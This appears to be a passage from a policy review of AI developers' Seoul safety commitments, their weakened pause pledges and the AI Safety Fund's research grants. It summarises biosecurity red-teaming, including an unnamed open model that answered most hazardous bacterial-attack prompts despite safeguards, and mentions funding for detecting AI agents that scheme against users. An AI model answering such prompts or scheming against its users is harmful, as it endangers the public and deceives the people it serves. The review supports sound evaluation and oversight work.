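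Outside the forum, compliance was worse. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu missed the deadline and still had no framework for severe risks when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed them, although IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul. Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but 01.AI and MiniMax did not, which brought the total to twelve of the twenty signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one by November 2025.

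Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog, graded the original 16 companies just after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta, had not met every part of the promise. Its highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecoms agency, splits the ten companies into four that complied partly and six that fell short.

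The most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), is harsher. It scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

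This is a demanding standard for a young industry, and the reviewers judged what companies had written rather than what they did. But a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard does not fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues also criticised phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in provisions as important as those on pausing development. The forum's brief is hedged in the same way. The brief cannot have caused all the hedging in companies' frameworks, since half the member firms already had theirs, but the forum could have asked for firmer wording and did not.

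### What happened to the promise to halt

Anthropic's first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, was the model for much of what followed. It committed the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this version the policy's most significant update yet.

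Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Heron's tests had produced clear results, but Anthropic's often had not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. Governments had moved slowly, and more capable models would need some safeguards that no company could provide alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which considers it "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable states.

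Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer pauses while its rivals continue, the least careful firms set the pace, and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research on the best models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", though it made some commitments that apply if competitors do the same.

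Anthropic is right that a pause by one firm might achieve little, but the 16 companies had made their promise together, which was supposed to reduce this problem. Anthropic gave up the commitment before it had been tested, conceding that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

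The new policy is better than the old one on transparency. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also explained the change at length, so it probably complied with the Seoul preamble, but it did not keep the unconditional promise in commitment 4.

Other member firms had made their promises conditional earlier, some on what rivals did, so none would have to stop if every firm waited for the others. Google warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework limited security measures to what was "commercially practicable". In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

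By July 2026, an expert panel for the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute is a campaigning organization, and several panel members share its concerns about advanced AI, so the panel's grades deserve some caution. But the companies' published policies support its finding about the commitments to pause, most clearly in Anthropic's case.

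### Voluntary promises and the law

The best argument for voluntary frameworks is that they existed before any law required them. Companies could try out thresholds and safeguards while legislators were still learning about frontier models, and could revise them faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Anthropic says its policy led it to build filters against biological and chemical misuse, which it put into service in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

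Some supporters of the commitments expected more than self-regulation. At the signing, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments, and Dan Hendrycks, then an adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for national laws.

Earlier pledges gave them good reason. At Bletchley, four developers had agreed to give governments access to models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given it to the UK's safety institute, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* described a study of past voluntary commitments in which companies did best on watermarking and similar measures and worst on securing model weights. One would expect companies to do less on safeguards they pay for when the public gets most of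 the benefit.

Mistral raised a different objection to self-regulation after the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade. It told Axios that letting "a handful of companies" decide safety behind closed doors was itself a risk, and that the remedy was open models that outsiders can examine. This is a reasonable complaint about a scheme in which developers choose their own thresholds, but a less convincing excuse for Mistral, which had promised to publish a framework and could have written one for open models, as Meta did.

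Legislators have since made parts of the voluntary scheme mandatory. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires frameworks.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also judge the risk acceptable before they proceed, which restores something close to the Seoul promise to halt. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, although the Act still applies to the company.

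The California law shares a weakness with the Seoul commitments, because both let each company write the framework it must follow. Precise thresholds make a company easier to fine, so the law could encourage the vague language that reviewers already complain about. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

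## The AI Safety Fund's first grants

The AI Safety Fund paid for research outside the Frontier Model Forum's member firms, which produced the Forum's guidance. The four founding companies set up the fund in October 2023 with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype). Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, replaces Schmidt himself on later donor lists, which do not include Amazon or Meta. The donors announced only a combined total of more than $10 million, which does not show how much came from the companies.

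The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund. In its launch announcement, the Frontier Model Forum said Meridian would have support from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience.

### Only deployed models

The fund would pay only for research on "deployed versions" of frontier models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This limit has practical advantages, since researchers can study a released model without negotiating access with its developer, and others can repeat the work.

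But a developer can do the most about a dangerous capability before it releases the model, when it can still delay the release or add safeguards. A study of the deployed version comes too late to inform those decisions.

Safeguards also make deployed models harder to measure. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit and one of the first grantees, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its biology tests. On the questions they answered, both outscored an unreleased model that SecureBio was testing.

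The rule did less harm to benchmarks than to other research, because a test developed on released models also works on unreleased ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI later gave SecureBio several pre-release versions of the model, including one that did not refuse requests. But that access depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and the fund could not have secured it for a grantee. The fund relaxed the rule for biology in November 2024, when its *AISF Biosecurity RFP* also allowed work on applications of frontier models and on specialised biological design tools.

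### The first round

In October 2023 the founders had promised a call for proposals within a few months. Instead, the fund announced on 1 April 2024 that its first grants would go to researchers it had invited, for new methods of evaluating models' capabilities and risks. It promised to name the recipients in July. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page dates the update on these grants to November 2024, four months later than promised. The first open calls came out the same month, thirteen months after the fund's launch.

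Invitations are a reasonable way to start quickly in a small field, but they don't let outsiders see who else could have done the work. In its announcements, the forum names two first-round projects but doesn't list all the grantees or the amounts they received. If the fund had about $10 million, the first round cost less than about $5 million, because the second cost more than $5 million and left some money unspent.

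### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's project was the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. The knowledge needed to solve them is hard to get from textbooks, and scientists usually learn it from colleagues.

SecureBio reported in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. It recruited many of the experts at a virology conference. After review, editing and trials on non-experts, 322 questions remained, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio gave the questions to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

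Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original 2025 results, scored 43.8%. It also beat 94% of the experts when each expert and the model answered the same questions.

The unreleased model that SecureBio tested in 2026 scored higher on the benchmark than any model SecureBio had tested before. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) placed Beam among the highest performers on the text-only questions, where experts averaged 21.1%. By then the full benchmark had 279 questions, so scores from 2025 and late 2026 are not strictly comparable.

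Still, a high score shows that a model can answer an expert's question about a failed experiment. A beginner may not know which question to ask or may not notice a wrong answer, and growing a virus also takes lab work. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Its scores are good evidence of what a model knows, but much weaker evidence of what an untrained person could do with that knowledge.

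### The bacterial benchmark

Nemesys Insights, a research company, built the other benchmark with Frontier Design Group. It covers the whole course of a bacterial attack, including planning and other tasks that require no biology. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) argued that existing tests paid too little attention to those tasks and to attackers with few skills. The benchmark has five levels: broad categories of activity, the elements of each category, specific tasks, the questions an attacker might have about a task, and the exact prompts that testers give a model.

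The team collected over 7,000 candidate prompts from web research, red-teaming and older benchmarks. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team cut these to 1,010 by removing duplicates, weak prompts and those that did not show whether a model added anything to ordinary search tools.

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, reported a trial on one openly available model. They withheld its name because it answered so many dangerous prompts. It refused only about 8% of the prompts, though the testers had tried to get round its safeguards. Fifteen specialists in biology, biosecurity and covert operations rated the answers, giving them an average of 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy and 4.8 for completeness.

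About 10% of the answers scored at least 6 out of 10 on accuracy, completeness and danger to the public, and about 1% scored at least 8 on all three. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk. But the 10% figure rises to 48% if an answer only has to be either dangerous or both accurate and complete. The team presented the two figures as lower and upper bounds.

An overall percentage can also mislead, as the team had pointed out in its first paper, because a model could fail three quarters of a test and still be dangerous if its remaining answers together explained one complete task. The benchmark's structure makes it possible to check for this, but the team published results only for the nine broad categories. The trial also had no control group. The team inferred from how it had chosen the prompts that the model added something to web search, and did not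 measure what people achieved with and without the model.

In June 2025 the forum said publication of the benchmark had to wait for a review of whether it would spread dangerous information. The second and third papers came out that December.

### The laboratory study

The forum also directly funded an experiment that tested what beginners could do in a real laboratory. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, co-funded the study, and the Packard Foundation also contributed. The forum announced the study in June 2025 in its *Latest from the FMF*.

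*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants tried five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless stand-ins, and participants received training only in safety and the basics of using AI.

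The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

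The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

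The study was too small because the tasks were harder than its planners had expected. They had predicted success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models helped more with step-by-step procedures than with choosing DNA fragments, where they often made mistakes.

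The benefit was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a beginner's help. Together, the two studies suggest that in mid-2025 AI could give beginners much of an expert's knowledge but little of the manual skill. That is some reassurance about the models of the time, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case.

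### The second round

The fund opened its second round to all applicants on 18 November 2024. Its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project, for work lasting up to a year. The fund planned to support eight to ten projects across cybersecurity and biosecurity. Academics, non-profits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could apply until 20 January 2025. Assessors would consider a project's likely impact, its feasibility and the team's record, among other things. The fund's *AISF AI Agent Evals RFP* covered AI agents and had a lower limit of $500,000.

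The Frontier Model Forum announced the results on 11 December 2025 in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Eleven grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, had received more than $5 million in total, an average of more than $450,000 each. They included Apollo Research, for tools that detect AI agents scheming against their users; the California Institute of Technology, for detecting biological threats; and Morgan State University, for comparing how people handle cybersecurity work with and without AI. SecureBio and Nemesys both received money again.

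Nearly eleven months passed between the deadline and the announcement. Some grantees may have started before the announcement, since the forum said they had already received the money. But a year-long project that started in December 2025 would produce results almost two years after the proposal. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a proposal to study the best deployed model as of January could be out of date before the work began. Researchers could rerun a benchmark on newer models at modest cost, but it is much harder to repeat a study with human volunteers, which the fund had specifically asked for.

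### A small fund

The AI Safety Fund made large grants but had little money overall. In 2024 the UK government offered £8.5 million for research on the safety of AI in society, with up to £200,000 per project, according to its *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid out $5.4 million through 141 grants in the eleven months to March 2024. The average grant was about $38,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn also supports, reported $21.29 million for a single round in 2023, including money from a partner programme. Neither charitable fund is only for AI safety.

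The fund was even smaller compared with later programmes. The UK AI Security Institute raised £27 million for its Alignment Project and chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications. OpenAI alone contributed £5.6 million, equivalent to well over half of the AI Safety Fund's original $10 million.

### Who controls the money

The 2024 call described the fund as "independent of its funders" and said that criticising them would not rule out a proposal. Applicants also had to meet a conflict-of-interest policy. The claim of independence had some basis because Meridian ran the fund, although people from AI companies could sit on the advisory committee.

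In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the forum took over the fund. The handover notice, preserved in an unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund website, praised the forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers". That connection may help the forum pick useful projects, but it is also the reason for having an outside administrator, because the forum answers to its member firms and four of them are among the fund's donors. The forum's current page about the fund mentions neither the conflict-of-interest policy nor the assurance to critics. Its December announcement refers to a "rigorous review process" but does not specify whether Meridian or the forum made the final choice.

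The laboratory study had a similar problem. In June 2025 the forum said an "independent advisory board" would review the results before publication and decide on their release. According to Hong and colleagues, the board included Chris Meserole, the forum's director, and a representative of Sentinel Bio. Staff from all six member firms helped with the study's design or operations, but Hong and colleagues said the funders had no authority over design or implementation. They also registered their main measure in advance and kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI, which makes it unlikely that the funders shaped the result.

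Several grantees also work with the companies. SecureBio needs developers' permission to test models before release, and Nemesys assessed Amazon's Nova Premier model in 2025. However, the Nemesys assessment was unfavorable to Amazon. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model directly answered 44 prompts that experts thought it should definitely refuse, and that Nemesys found it had an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's biological threshold. SecureBio's virology results were also unfavorable to OpenAI.

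So there is little sign that the donors influenced what grantees found. Their influence over which questions get money is a more serious concern. The fund invited proposals for technical research, which excludes, for example, a study of whether the member firms kept their Seoul promises. SecureBio, a grantee, complained in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that companies often decide what outside evaluators may test, and that nothing obliges them to act on the findings. The forum now decides which safety and security problems are urgent, and it plans to spend the rest of the fund on "narrowly-scoped" projects aimed at them.
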